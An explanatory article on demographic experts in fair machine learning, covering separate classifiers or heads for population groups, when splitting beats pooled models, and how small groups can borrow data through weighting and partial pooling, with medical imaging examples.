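# Demographic experts: separate representations and classifiers for different population groups

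## What a demographic expert is and what problem it addresses

A demographic expert is a part of a prediction model reserved for one population group, such as women or patients over 60. It pairs a representation (the list of numbers into which a neural network turns an image or a record) shaped to that group with a classifier trained on the group's own data. The phrase comes from *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an Ohio State University study of medical and face images whose final version appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a separate classifier for each group, and engineers had long built "mixtures of experts", networks that divide their inputs among several sub-networks.

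The problem is that a model can do well on average but poorly for some groups of people. Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gets 50%. The network's overall AUC was 84%, but when the patients were split at age 60, it was 88% for one group and 75% for the other. The lower figure is the model's worst-group performance, which some papers call max-min fairness, and the 13-point difference is its performance gap.

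### Why the largest group dominates

A classifier usually learns by minimising its average error on the training data, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to bring the mean penalty down. Suppose the data include a group attribute, written A: a recorded characteristic, such as sex, age band or race, that divides people into groups. If group a supplies nₐ of the n training examples and has an average loss of Rₐ, training lowers the sum

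R = Σₐ (nₐ / n) Rₐ.

The gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, splits up in the same way, so each group's influence on the model is proportional to its share of the data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the automated scoring of school science answers. High-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of the data, so a model could misjudge most of them with almost no effect on its average loss. Even for a larger minority, in a 95:5 split, a change that lowers the majority's loss by 1 unit and raises the minority's by 10 still lowers the average loss.

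If one rule works for every group, a minority group is not harmed by being outnumbered, because the model can learn the right rule from the majority's data. Problems arise when groups need different rules and a single model has to compromise between them.

In an image network, the compromise can occur in the encoder or the classifier head. The encoder f turns an input x into a representation f(x), which in ResNet-18 is a list of 512 numbers. The classifier head h, the last and usually small part of the network, turns the representation into a prediction. A pooled model has one encoder and one head, trained on the data of all groups together. It is group-blind if it does not receive the group attribute as an input.

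### How groups differ

Groups can differ in their inputs, in how those inputs relate to the outcome, and in how common the outcome is. These differences need different remedies.

A group's feature distribution, P(X | A), is the spread of its inputs, and it can differ between groups. For example, *Assessment of the Breast Density Prevalence in Swiss Women* found extremely dense breast tissue in 34% of women aged 40 to 44 and in 10% or less of women over 55. A network trained mostly on older women's mammograms has few training images like those of younger women, whether or not a suspicious shadow implies the same thing at both ages. Differences in care can also change the feature distribution. If doctors diagnose one group later, the same disease looks more advanced in that group's chest X-rays. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) calls this a presentation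 disparity.

The labelling function, P(Y | X, A), is the probability of each label for a given input in a given group, and it can differ between groups. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen from transmitted light, are an example. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, used published error figures for the devices to model the chance that a patient with a reassuring reading in fact has dangerously low oxygen, below 88%. At a reading of 94%, the chance was 14% for Black patients and 7% for White patients. A model given only the reading has to make the same prediction for both groups. A race-specific classifier could correct for this, but it would be using race as a proxy for skin melanin, and Benner and colleagues would rather change the sensor. They estimate that using light of a single wavelength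 would cut the risk by 83% for Black patients and 65% for White patients.

The outcome rate, P(Y | A), is the simplest of the three. Review Education Group reports that glaucoma affects 3.15% of Black adults and 1.42% of White adults in the United States. IHME (2024), a health-statistics institute, puts the ratio at about three to one for glaucoma that affects vision. Such a difference changes what an image implies, even if the disease looks identical in both groups. By Bayes' rule, with prevalences of 3.15% and 1.42%, a scan that is 20 times as likely to come from a diseased eye as from a healthy one implies a 39% chance of glaucoma for a Black adult and 22% for a White adult.

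In that case, a separate decision threshold for each group is enough, without a new representation, because the higher base rate multiplies the odds of every patient in that group by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) make the related point that the mapping from image features to disease may remain valid when groups differ in composition and prevalence, but a single threshold will then perform unequally.

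Demographic experts are much less promising for groups whose labels differ in quality. If doctors systematically miss a disease in one group, that group's recorded labelling function differs because the records are wrong, and a classifier trained on that group alone will learn the error. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested something close to this. They relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained disease classifiers on the result and scored them on clean labels. Where a network could not easily tell the groups apart from the image, accuracy did not fall significantly, because sharing a rule with the other group mostly made up for the wrong labels. Where the groups were easy to tell apart, the mislabelled group lost the most accuracy. Training a separate classifier for each group can therefore remove the protection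 that a shared rule gives against label errors, as well as the compromise it makes between groups.

### Two groups with opposite patterns

*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives a small example in which the compromise is as bad as it can be. Group A has 604 people and group B has 600. Each person has two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and a positive or negative label. The table shows the number of positive and negative cases for each combination of features, along with the prediction that makes the fewest errors. Three of the four combinations have identical counts and share a column.

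| Data | x₁ and x₂ both 0 | Each of the other three combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 positive, 101 negative: predict negative | 101 positive, 50 negative: predict positive |
| Group B | 100 positive, 50 negative: predict positive | 50 positive, 100 negative: predict negative |
| Both groups pooled | 150 positive, 151 negative: predict negative | 151 positive, 150 negative: predict positive |

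Each combination of features makes up a quarter of each group, so the groups have the same feature distribution. Their labelling functions are opposed, so whatever predicts a positive label in A predicts a negative one in B. The best classifier for each group misclassifies 200 people, an error rate of 33%.

A group-blind classifier uses only the pooled counts, where a single person decides the majority in each combination. It learns exactly A's rule, which produces 200 errors in A (33%) and 400 in B (67%). Random guessing would have been more accurate for B. B's rule would have produced 604 errors in total, against 600 for A's, so the classifier favors A because of a difference of four errors among 1,204 people.

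A group-blind classifier can achieve equal accuracy by following A's pattern for two of the four combinations and B's for the other two. It then makes 302 errors among A's 604 people and 300 among B's 600, an error rate of 50% for each group. This closes the gap, but A is much worse off than before, and B's error rate is still far above the 33% that its own classifier would give it. No other group-blind rule has better worst-group performance on these data, so trying to help the worst-off group would give the same result. Only a prediction that depends on the group gets both error rates down to 33%.

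Real groups will rarely show such directly opposite patterns. In the oximeter example, a lower reading means higher risk in every group, and only the size of the risk differs. The table shows how much harm pooling can do, but it provides little evidence of how much it usually does.

### Five designs, in order of separation

A designer who has the group attribute can make more or less use of it. In the formulas below, a is the person's group.

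1. Ignore the group: h(f(x)).
2. Add the group as an input: h(f(x), a).
3. Give each group its own head: hₐ(f(x)).
4. Give each group its own representation and head: hₐ(fₐ(x)).
5. Let a gate assign experts: Σₑ πₑ Eₑ(x), where Eₑ is one of several sub-networks and πₑ is the weight that the gate gives it for this input.

A model that isn't given a person's group may still infer it from the input. Jones and Glocker write the best group-blind prediction as a weighted mix of the groups' own labelling functions, p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x), where the weights depend on how well the input identifies the group. Chest X-rays identify sex almost completely, and networks trained to predict it from them reached an AUC of about 0.98. On such images, a group-blind network can in principle learn a separate rule for each sex. In one set of retinal photographs, the AUC was only 0.64, so the recorded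 attribute supplies information that the network could not easily get from the image.

Adding the group as an input can be enough for a sufficiently flexible model, but it fails for simple ones. Dwork and colleagues describe a majority whose label is positive when a feature x₁ is above zero and a minority for whom the opposite holds. A linear classifier that also receives the group can use a different threshold for each, but it applies the same weight to x₁ in both, so it cannot exceed 50% accuracy on both at once. Two separate linear classifiers make no errors. Decision trees of limited size have the same problem, while a tree of unlimited size can branch on the group first and then classify each group separately.

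Decoupled classifiers are separate classifiers for each group, and the person's group attribute determines which one is used. The early papers worked with tabular data and trained a whole model for each group. For images, the groups usually share an encoder and each has its own head, so an extra group adds only a head and the encoder still learns from everybody. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related "domain-independent" method. It also trains a head per group, but it takes the prediction from the head with the strongest output, so the person's group doesn't have to be specified at prediction time. If the shared encoder has discarded a detail that matters mainly for a small group, separate heads cannot recover it.

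A demographic expert, as Tan and colleagues use the term, therefore has its own representation as well as its own head. Their method, FairSDE, trains one ResNet-18 for all groups rather than a separate encoder for each. Extra loss terms push the groups into different regions of the representation space, and each group then gets its own linear head. With two groups and two classes, the heads add only 2,052 parameters. So the fₐ in the list above describes where a group's representations lie, and two experts can share every layer but the last.

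A gate allows partial separation between groups. In *DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026), the group label selects a gate, which scores a set of experts shared by all groups, keeps the few with the highest scores and mixes their outputs. Two groups can use the same experts for most of an image and different ones for the rest. The groups need not be demographic. *DuetMoE* uses hospitals and tumour stages as well as race. Tian and colleagues also warn that a good group average can hide patients whom the model serves badly. This limitation applies to every measure defined so far, including worst-group performance.

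### Helping some groups and harming none

Much of the research on fair classification aims at parity, meaning equal scores or equal error rates across groups. Ustun and colleagues accept parity as a suitable aim in hiring or sentencing, where unequal treatment may be wrong in itself. In medicine, they appeal to two older principles, doing the best one can for each patient and doing no harm. A method that worsens diagnosis for one group to match another violates both.

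This "levelling down" happens in practice. Tan and colleagues tested a method called FSCL+ on the skin images. It trains a network to remove group information from its representations. FSCL+ cut the AUC gap between men and women from 2.8 points to 0.8, but it also lowered the AUC for the worse-served sex, the group it was meant to help, from 82.8% to 81.8%.

Minimizing the worst-off group's loss is safer than equalizing losses across groups. *M²FGB* (2025), a paper on training boosted decision trees, includes a theorem that the model with the lowest worst-group loss leaves every group at least as well off as any model with equal losses. If every group has loss c under the equal-loss model, the highest group loss under the other model is at most c, so no group does worse. However, either model may still be worse for some group than the ordinary pooled model.

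Tan and colleagues set a no-harm condition, which requires that no group do worse than it would under the pooled model. In terms of loss, Rₐ(expert) ≤ Rₐ(pooled) for every group a. Within that limit, they try to raise worst-group performance or narrow the gap between groups. Ustun and colleagues had earlier set the same condition, which they called "rationality", and also required that no group prefer another group's classifier.

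Such a condition is hard to meet with one model. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that if a model has the lowest average loss in its family, any other model in the family with different group losses is worse for at least one group, since otherwise its average would be lower. The proof concerns an exact minimum over the whole population. A network trained on limited data does not reach that minimum, so a better training method can sometimes help every group. Still, the result explains why separate models are attractive. They enlarge the family, so one group's classifier can change while the others stay the same.

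The condition is weaker than its name may suggest, because it permits any gap that the pooled model already had and is easy to satisfy if that model was carelessly trained. Someone also has to check that it holds, because an expert trained on few patients can easily be worse than the model it replaces. FairSDE therefore keeps the pooled model as a fallback and uses a group's expert only where it performs better on held-out data.

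## When separate models can beat a pooled one, given enough data

With unlimited data, no group would lose accuracy by having its own classifier, so FairSDE's fallback would be unnecessary. A group's best classifier is at least as accurate for that group as any other in the same family, including the pooled one. Real groups have limited data, so their classifiers can overfit, but ignoring overfitting gives an upper bound on the gain from separate classifiers. That bound depends on how the groups differ and how flexible the models are.

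Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, give a condition for separate models to have any advantage. They compare the best possible prediction from the inputs alone, P(Y | X), with the best possible from the inputs and the group, P(Y | X, A). The two are the same if people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group, as happens when groups differ only in their feature distributions. They differ when a disease looks the same in both groups but is more common in one, as in the glaucoma example. A model that uses the group should then do better, although it may not need a separate classifier for each group.

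### The cost of coupling

Dwork and colleagues measure how much a family of classifiers loses by having to use one member for everybody. Let C be the family (all linear classifiers, for example), D a population and L the average loss in that population. The cost of coupling is

max over D of [ min over c in C of L(c) − min over c₁, …, c_K in C of L(c₁, …, c_K) ],

where the second term gives each group k its own classifier cₖ. The single classifier c also receives the group as an input, so the comparison is between two ways of using the group attribute.

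If the cost is φ, there is a population in which, whatever single classifier is used, some group could reduce its loss by at least φ by switching to another classifier in the same family. This is because the overall loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, and the average cannot fall by φ unless at least one group's loss falls by at least that much.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the cost is at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size. For linear classifiers, the proof uses a yes-or-no version of their earlier example, in which a feature predicts opposite outcomes in two groups. Suppose that a feature x and the group a are each 0 or 1, that all four combinations are equally common, and that the label is positive when x and a differ. A linear classifier predicts a positive label when w₁x + w₂a + b ≥ 0. To get all four combinations right,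 it needs

- w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0, for the two positive cases;
- b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, for the two negative cases.

Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, and adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These cannot both hold, so the pooled classifier gets at least one of the four combinations wrong, an error rate of at least 25%, while separate classifiers get all four right.

The group input does not help because the term w₂a only moves group 1's threshold. Adding a product term, w₃xa, would solve the problem by making the weight on x equal to w₁ in one group and w₁ + w₃ in the other. With a product term for every feature, a single linear model can represent any pair of separate linear models, one per group.

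The proof for decision trees works similarly. Take four yes-or-no features, one of which is the group, and let the label be positive when an odd number of them are "yes". Within each group, a tree with 8 leaves, one for each combination of the other three features, can classify everyone correctly. A single 8-leaf tree for both groups misclassifies at least a quarter of people, but a single tree with 16 leaves, the same total as the two separate trees, makes no errors. Part of the cost of coupling therefore comes from the size limit, which a designer could remove by allowing a larger model.

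The cost of coupling is a worst case over all possible populations, so a value of 1/4 doesn't imply a loss near that size on a typical dataset. Simple models can still lose accuracy from pooling on real data. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained logistic regressions on 25,366 patient records to predict deaths. A single model with sex and age band as inputs had an AUC of 84.8% on test data. Separate models for the six combinations reached 88.0%, and all six groups had a higher AUC than under a group-blind model.

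### The benefit of splitting

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, ask how much separate classifiers would help two particular groups, rather than the worst pair imaginable. They use a group-blind classifier as the baseline and judge each option by the group it serves worse. If Lₐ(h) is the loss of classifier h in group a, the benefit of splitting is

min over h of [ max over a of Lₐ(h) ] − max over a of [ min over h of Lₐ(h) ].

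The first term is the lowest worst-group loss that a single classifier can achieve. The second is the worst-group loss when each group has its own best classifier. In the basic definition, h can be any function, so model size does not affect either term.

Let the labelling functions y₀(x) and y₁(x) give the probability of a positive label in each of the two groups. Suppose the loss is the average absolute error in the predicted probability, |h(x) − yₐ(x)|. Each group's best classifier is then its own labelling function, which has zero loss, so the benefit of splitting is the lowest worst-group loss that a group-blind classifier can achieve. Outcomes may still be partly random, so even classifiers with zero loss can give wrong diagnoses, and more of them in one group than in the other.

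The main theorem in Wang and colleagues puts upper and lower bounds on the benefit, based on how much the labelling functions disagree and how much the feature distributions overlap. Splitting helps most when groups have similar inputs but different labelling functions. If the feature distributions are identical, the bounds meet and give

benefit = ½ E|y₁(X) − y₀(X)|,

or half the average disagreement. For example, if the labelling functions differ by 0.2 everywhere, the benefit is 0.1. A scan that implies a 50% risk in one group and 70% in the other leads a group-blind classifier to predict 60%, which is 10 points off for both. In Ustun and colleagues' example of two groups with opposite patterns, the labelling functions differ by about 0.34 for every combination of features. The benefit is therefore about 0.17, which matches the fall in worst-group error from 50% to 33%.

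More accurate probabilities don't always lead to better decisions. If doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 40%, predictions of 50%, 60% and 70% all lead to treatment. If one group's risk is 20 percentage points higher for every input, the pooled model's compromise prediction still ranks patients within each group correctly, so separate classifiers would not raise either group's AUC.

The gain can also have little effect on the average loss. Wang and colleagues show that the average loss falls by at most the minority's share of the population multiplied by the average disagreement among its members. For a minority of 5% and a disagreement of 0.2, the reduction is at most 0.01.

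Three extreme cases show what the theorem implies:

- **The same labelling function.** The benefit is zero, however different the groups' inputs are. The shared labelling function is itself a group-blind classifier and is the best one for both groups.
- **The same feature distribution.** The benefit is half the average disagreement, as above. The inputs provide no clue to the group, so a group-blind classifier has to compromise everywhere.
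- **No overlap in features.** The benefit is zero, even if the labelling functions are completely different.

### Why groups with nothing in common may gain nothing

In the last case, no input occurs in both groups, so the input reveals the group. A group-blind classifier can therefore follow y₀ on the inputs that occur only in group 0 and y₁ on those that occur only in group 1, just as two separate classifiers would. This looks paradoxical because groups with different inputs and different rules seem to be the best candidates for separate models.

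Most groups overlap to some extent. Wang and colleagues derive an exact expression for the benefit that covers these cases too. If the labelling functions differ by d everywhere, it simplifies to

benefit = d × e,

where e is the error rate of the best possible guess at a person's group from the input, when the groups are mixed in the proportion that makes guessing hardest. For identical feature distributions e is ½, and for distributions with no overlap it is 0.

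Networks identified the group from Jones and Glocker's chest X-rays with an AUC of about 98%, and from their retinal photographs with an AUC of about 64%. If the networks' scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, these AUCs correspond to error rates of about 7% and 40%. With a disagreement of 0.2, the benefit of splitting would then be about 0.015 on the X-rays and 0.08 on the retinal photographs. The benefit would be smaller if a better network could tell the groups apart more reliably.

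These results assume that the group-blind classifier can be any function. A more limited model may be unable to represent both groups' rules, even when the correct rule is clear from the input. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a single numerical feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −2 in group 0 and at 2 in group 1. The label is positive above −2 in group 0 and below 2 in group 1. If each classifier can use only one cut-off, separate classifiers make no errors, but any shared classifier gets at least half of one group wrong, so the benefit of splitting is ½.

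If the classifier can predict a positive label within an interval, the interval from −2 to 2 works for both groups, with errors for only about 3 people in 100,000. Splitting then has almost no benefit because an interval has two cut-offs, one for each group's rule.

For neural networks with one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues prove a version of the upper bound with an extra term that accounts for the network's limited size. Under certain smoothness conditions, that term shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of hidden units, so halving it takes four times as many units. The result applies to the best network of a given size, which training may not find.

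They also compared separate and group-blind classifiers on 40 public datasets with at least 8,000 records per group, which limited the effect of overfitting. Splitting brought little gain where the two groups' best classifiers were similar. Where both the classifiers and the feature distributions differed, splitting always helped logistic regression, but on some datasets it did little for decision trees up to seven levels deep. This fits the idea that flexible models need less splitting. However, the "group" in each dataset was its first yes-or-no feature, so the results are poor evidence of how often demographic groups would benefit.

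### Is a flexible model that sees the group enough?

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, suggest that separate classifiers may be unnecessary. If the group is known at prediction time, a designer can add it to the model's inputs. They write that, with a sufficiently rich family of models, this is "equivalent to training separate classifiers". Unlike separate classifiers, a single model can also learn from all the groups' data where the same rule applies to them.

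This is right as a claim about what a model can represent. Adding the group to the input removes any overlap between groups, because a record marked "group 0" can never be identical to one marked "group 1". The best pooled prediction is still a mix of the groups' labelling functions, and Martinez and colleagues show that this holds however heavily training weights each group. But when the input includes the group, the mix contains only the labelling function of the person's own group, so with unlimited data and a rich enough model, even a tiny minority gets its best possible prediction.

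Whether a real network is rich enough depends partly on where the group enters it. If a designer appends the group to the 512 numbers that ResNet-18 passes to its linear head, the head can use the group only to add a constant to each group's score. That is enough if the groups differ only in how common the outcome is, but not if a feature has different implications in each group, unless the encoder can infer the group from the image. Feeding the group into an earlier layer or adding a hidden layer to the head would relax this restriction.

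Dwork and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they trained linear classifiers to recognise suits, using image features from an existing network. Only 44 of the 506 pictures of suits showed women. Adding gender as an input did not change which ten pictures of women the classifier ranked highest. Separate classifiers for men and women replaced two of the ten, including a woman in a tuxedo. Overall accuracy was 94.5% with either approach.

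In a larger test, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, predicted deaths in hospital from the records of 212,140 Stanford patients. Their pooled neural network's inputs included race, ethnicity, sex and age. Separate models for each group generally performed no better, except that they predicted risk slightly more accurately for patients under 45, reducing the average calibration error by about 0.003. On two intensive-care databases, the pooled models did best overall and for each group.

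These results would occur if the pooled network had already learned a suitable rule for each group, if the groups had much the same labelling function, or if overfitting cancelled out any gains from separate models. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their large models and datasets may hide benefits that would appear with simpler models, smaller cohorts or very unequal groups.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found more mixed results. On the 25,366 records, separate models worked best for logistic regression, while a single model with an input for each combination of sex and age band worked best for neural networks. This supports the argument from flexibility. But on a cardiac dataset of 1,341 patients, the group inputs worked best for logistic regression and separate models worked best for neural networks. That dataset is small and split into four groups, so chance could explain the reversal. Still,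 using a neural network does not by itself determine whether separate models or a pooled one will work better.

Separate experts let a simple model or a linear head give the same feature a different weight for each group. They don't expand what a large network can represent if it receives group membership early enough, so any gain must come from training. A pooled network may be able to represent a minority's rule but fail to learn it, because the minority contributes so little to each training step. Training a head only on the minority's data prevents the majority's data from shifting it towards the majority's rule. But the head then learns nothing directly from the majority's examples, and this loss may outweigh the benefit if the minority is small.

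## Why small groups overfit and how they can borrow data

If a classifier has a true error rate of 20% in some group, the rate measured on a random sample of 50 people from that group will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. With 5,000 people, it will typically be off by about 0.6. Training compares many classifiers and keeps one that makes few errors on the sample. If the sample is small, some mediocre classifiers will do well on it by luck, and training is likely to pick one of them. This is called overfitting, and it can make a group's own classifier less accurate for that group than the pooled model.

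The extra loss from choosing a classifier using limited data is called estimation error, and it shrinks as the group's sample grows. Examples from other groups can also reduce it, but if those groups follow a different rule, their examples pull the classifier towards that rule. Adding more outside examples does not remove this mismatch error. A separate classifier has no mismatch error but may have a lot of estimation error, so the designer must decide how much mismatch error to accept for a small group in order to reduce its estimation error.

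### Giving other groups' data a lower weight

Dwork and colleagues propose training the classifier for group k on everyone's data, with the group's own examples at full weight and all others at a weight θ between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 0 gives a separate classifier, and setting it to 1 gives a pooled one. Each group has its own θ.

They then bound how much worse the trained classifier can be, for group k, than the best one in the same family. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is at most

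f(θ) = [√(2(n_k + θ²n_o)L) + θ·n_o·Δ] / (n_k + θ·n_o).

Here n_k is the number of examples from the group, n_o is the number from everyone else, and L = ln(2|C|/δ), where |C| is the number of classifiers in the family. If one classifier beats another by some margin in group k, the margin among everyone else differs by at most Δ. Δ can be zero even if one population is much harder to classify than the other, as long as the margins between classifiers are the same in both.

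The square-root term is the estimation error. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. The term with Δ is the mismatch error, Δ multiplied by the outside examples' share of the total weight.

For example, a dataset might have 500 people in the group and 9,500 outside it, with Δ = 0.1 and L = 17.5. That value of L corresponds to a family of about a million classifiers and a 5% chance that the bound fails.

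| Weight θ | Estimation error | Mismatch error | Bound f(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate) | 0.265 | 0 | 0.265 |
| 1/20 | 0.139 | 0.049 | 0.188 |
| 1/3 (best) | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.150 |
| 1 (pooled) | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.154 |

Setting the derivative of f to zero gives a condition for the best weight:

Δ√(1 + θ²n_o/n_k) = (1 − θ)√(2L/n_k).

In the example, both sides equal 0.176 at θ = 1/3. The right side is zero at θ = 1, so the best weight is below 1 whenever Δ is positive. The best weight is only slightly better than full pooling here, and a weight of 1/20 already achieves about two-thirds of the gain from borrowing.

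The condition also gives the size at which a group should stop borrowing. At θ = 0 the left side is Δ and the right side is √(2L/n_k), so the best weight is 0 once n_k reaches 2L/Δ², or 3,500 people in this example. This threshold doesn't depend on n_o, the number of outside examples, but it rises to 14,000 people if Δ is 0.05 and falls to 875 if Δ is 0.2. If the 9,500 others form a single group, they are past the threshold and should ignore the 500, while the 500 should borrow heavily from them.

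Between these extremes, partial pooling is best. For a group of 2,000 with the same 9,500 others, the bound is 0.132 for training alone, 0.138 for full pooling, and 0.123 for partial pooling at a weight of about 0.18.

These figures are guarantees that hold for any data satisfying the assumptions, and the actual excess loss will usually be much lower. They are more useful for showing how the balance shifts with sample size than for setting θ. A designer rarely knows Δ, and 500 people are a small sample for estimating it. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues therefore chose θ by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. They tried 0 and the powers of two from 1/1,024 to 1, and kept the weight that worked best for each group.

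### Tests with small and large groups

They ran this procedure on datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and 45 remained after exclusions. Each had at most 20 features. They split each dataset into two groups by a yes-or-no feature, with at least 100 examples in each group, so most of the groups were not demographic. They used linear regression and scored it by the average of the two groups' squared errors.

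With borrowed data, the separate models beat a group-blind model on many datasets and did worse on far fewer. When Dwork and colleagues set θ to 0, so that no data was borrowed, a pooled model with group as an input clearly beat the separate models on a number of datasets. This was a mild test of overfitting because each separate model was a linear regression on 20 features, with only 21 coefficients. Models with more parameters would probably overfit more unless something else limited it.

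Wang and colleagues also examine the benefit of splitting, the drop in worst-group loss from using separate classifiers, when all the classifiers learn from a finite sample. It can then be negative. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it lies between

½ × (disagreement) − (distance) − 3 × (training error) − Ω

and

(disagreement) + Ω.

The disagreement is the share of a group's examples on which the two trained classifiers give different labels. The lower bound uses the group where this share is larger and the upper bound uses the other group. The distance measures how far apart the groups' inputs are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The training error is the average for the two separate classifiers. The last term accounts for overfitting:

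Ω = 4√([2D·ln(6n) + 2·ln(8/δ)] / n),

where n is the size of the smaller group and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. For linear classifiers, D is the number of features plus one.

The theorem shows which factors matter, but its lower bound is too loose to guide a decision about a small group. For a linear classifier with ten features and δ = 5%, Ω is about 2.4 when the smaller group has 500 people and 0.7 when it has 8,000. Half the disagreement can't exceed 0.5, so the bound can't guarantee any gain from splitting until the smaller group has roughly 17,000 people.

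Their experiment on 40 datasets excluded small groups, so it does not fill this gap, but it supports the large-sample theory. Splitting reduced the loss a lot on the two datasets where the groups' classifiers differed and their inputs were similar. The test by Dwork and colleagues allowed groups of 100, and separate models sometimes did worse than the pooled model. Sample size is a likely reason, but the pooled model also had the group attribute as an input, which made it harder to beat.

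### Pulling groups towards a common model

A single weight θ discounts everything that the outside data could contribute. This is wasteful if two groups share most of a rule and differ in one part of it, such as the effect of blood pressure. Partial pooling allows a model to share some parts more than others. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write each group's parameters as a shared part plus a departure, β_k = β₀ + d_k. Training then minimises

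Σ_k R_k(β₀ + d_k) + λ·P(d₁, …, d_K),

where R_k is the loss in group k and P is a penalty that grows with the departures. If λ is zero, the groups have separate models. If it is very large, all departures vanish and the model is fully pooled.

The simplest case is the estimation of a single number per group, such as the rate of a disease. Hierarchical models treat the groups' true rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimate each one as

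w × (the group's observed rate) + (1 − w) × (the common rate), with w = s² / (s² + v_k).

Here s² is the variance of the groups' true rates around the common rate, and v_k is the sampling variance of the group's observed rate. Suppose the common rate is 20% and groups typically differ from it by 5 percentage points. For a group of 64 people, w is then 0.5. For a group of 41 people with an observed rate of 32%, w is 0.39 and the estimate is 24.7%. A group of 5,000 keeps almost exactly its observed rate.

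The same idea works for models with many coefficients. *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether patients will return to hospital or die within 30 days. The groups are diagnoses. The hospital data contained more than 700 of them, nested within about 25 broader categories. Each coefficient is the sum of a common effect, a category effect and a diagnosis effect. The penalty on each effect is multiplied by (n/n_d)^¼, where n is the total number of patients and n_d is the number used to estimate that effect. The penalty on an effect estimated from 1% of the patients is therefore about three times the penalty on the common effect.

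In simulations with 40 subgroups and 60 predictors, the best version of this method had its clearest advantage at 30 or 50 patients per subgroup. At 200, all the penalised regressions performed similarly. The simulated effects followed the nested structure that the method assumes, which favours it. A simpler version did no better than ordinary pooled penalised regression. Jiang and colleagues think that its penalties on small groups were so heavy that most of the group effects became zero; partial pooling can therefore become full pooling unintentionally.

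Another approach is to train the pooled model first and then adjust it for each group. *Pretraining and the Lasso* (Craig, Pilanci and colleagues, 2024) uses a setting α to control how far each group's model may depart from the pooled one. The group's model starts from (1 − α) times the pooled prediction and is fitted to what remains. The penalty for using a feature is 1/α times as large if the pooled model did not use that feature. At α = 1 the groups have separate models, and at α = 0 each group is nearly restricted to the pooled model.

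Craig and colleagues tested this on 714 patients across three types of cancer, using the activity of 2,000 genes to predict how long each patient would stay free of disease. The table gives the C-index, the chance that a model correctly ranks two patients by that time. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Cancer | Patients | Overall model | Separate models | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 72 | 52% | 53% | 76% |
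| Stomach | 258 | 48% | 42% | 49% |
| Prostate | 384 | 43% | 67% | 67% |

The smallest group gained most, as the theory suggests. However, the test set held only a fifth of the patients, including about 14 with pancreatic cancer, so the jump to 76% could be largely luck. For stomach cancer, none of the three models did better than guessing.

*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) finds that partial pooling of estimates from several groups is most likely to reduce error when a group's own estimate is noisy and the common centre is close to the group's true value. A small minority with an unusual rule has a noisy estimate, but the centre mostly reflects the majority, so shrinkage may pull the minority's model towards the majority's rule, which a demographic expert is supposed to avoid. Bi and colleagues call harm from incompatible sources negative transfer.

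Standard methods do little to protect such a group. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes the problem in small area estimation, the branch of statistics that makes estimates for places and subgroups with too few respondents. The usual models use one variance setting to control how strongly they pull every area, and every part of the regression, towards the centre, so they treat an unusual group like a typical one of the same size. One remedy is to have each group borrow mainly from similar groups. Craig and colleagues describe an existing method for this, Laplacian-regularised stratified modelling, in which the designer specifies which groups are alike and a penalty pulls those groups together. For example, a model for patients in their seventies could borrow mainly from data on patients in their sixties and eighties.

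A neural network with a shared encoder and a separate head for each group also partly pools the groups' data, which reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it. With ResNet-18 and two classes, each head has 1,026 parameters, which is still a lot to learn from a few hundred patients without regularization.

### How error falls as the sample grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error in group g as

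error_g ≈ a·n_g^(−p) + b·n^(−q) + c,

where n_g is the group's number of training examples, n is the total number, and the other letters are constants to fit. Only the group's own data reduce the first term, while anyone's data reduce the second. The constant c remains even with unlimited data. For separate models b is zero, because other groups' data play no part.

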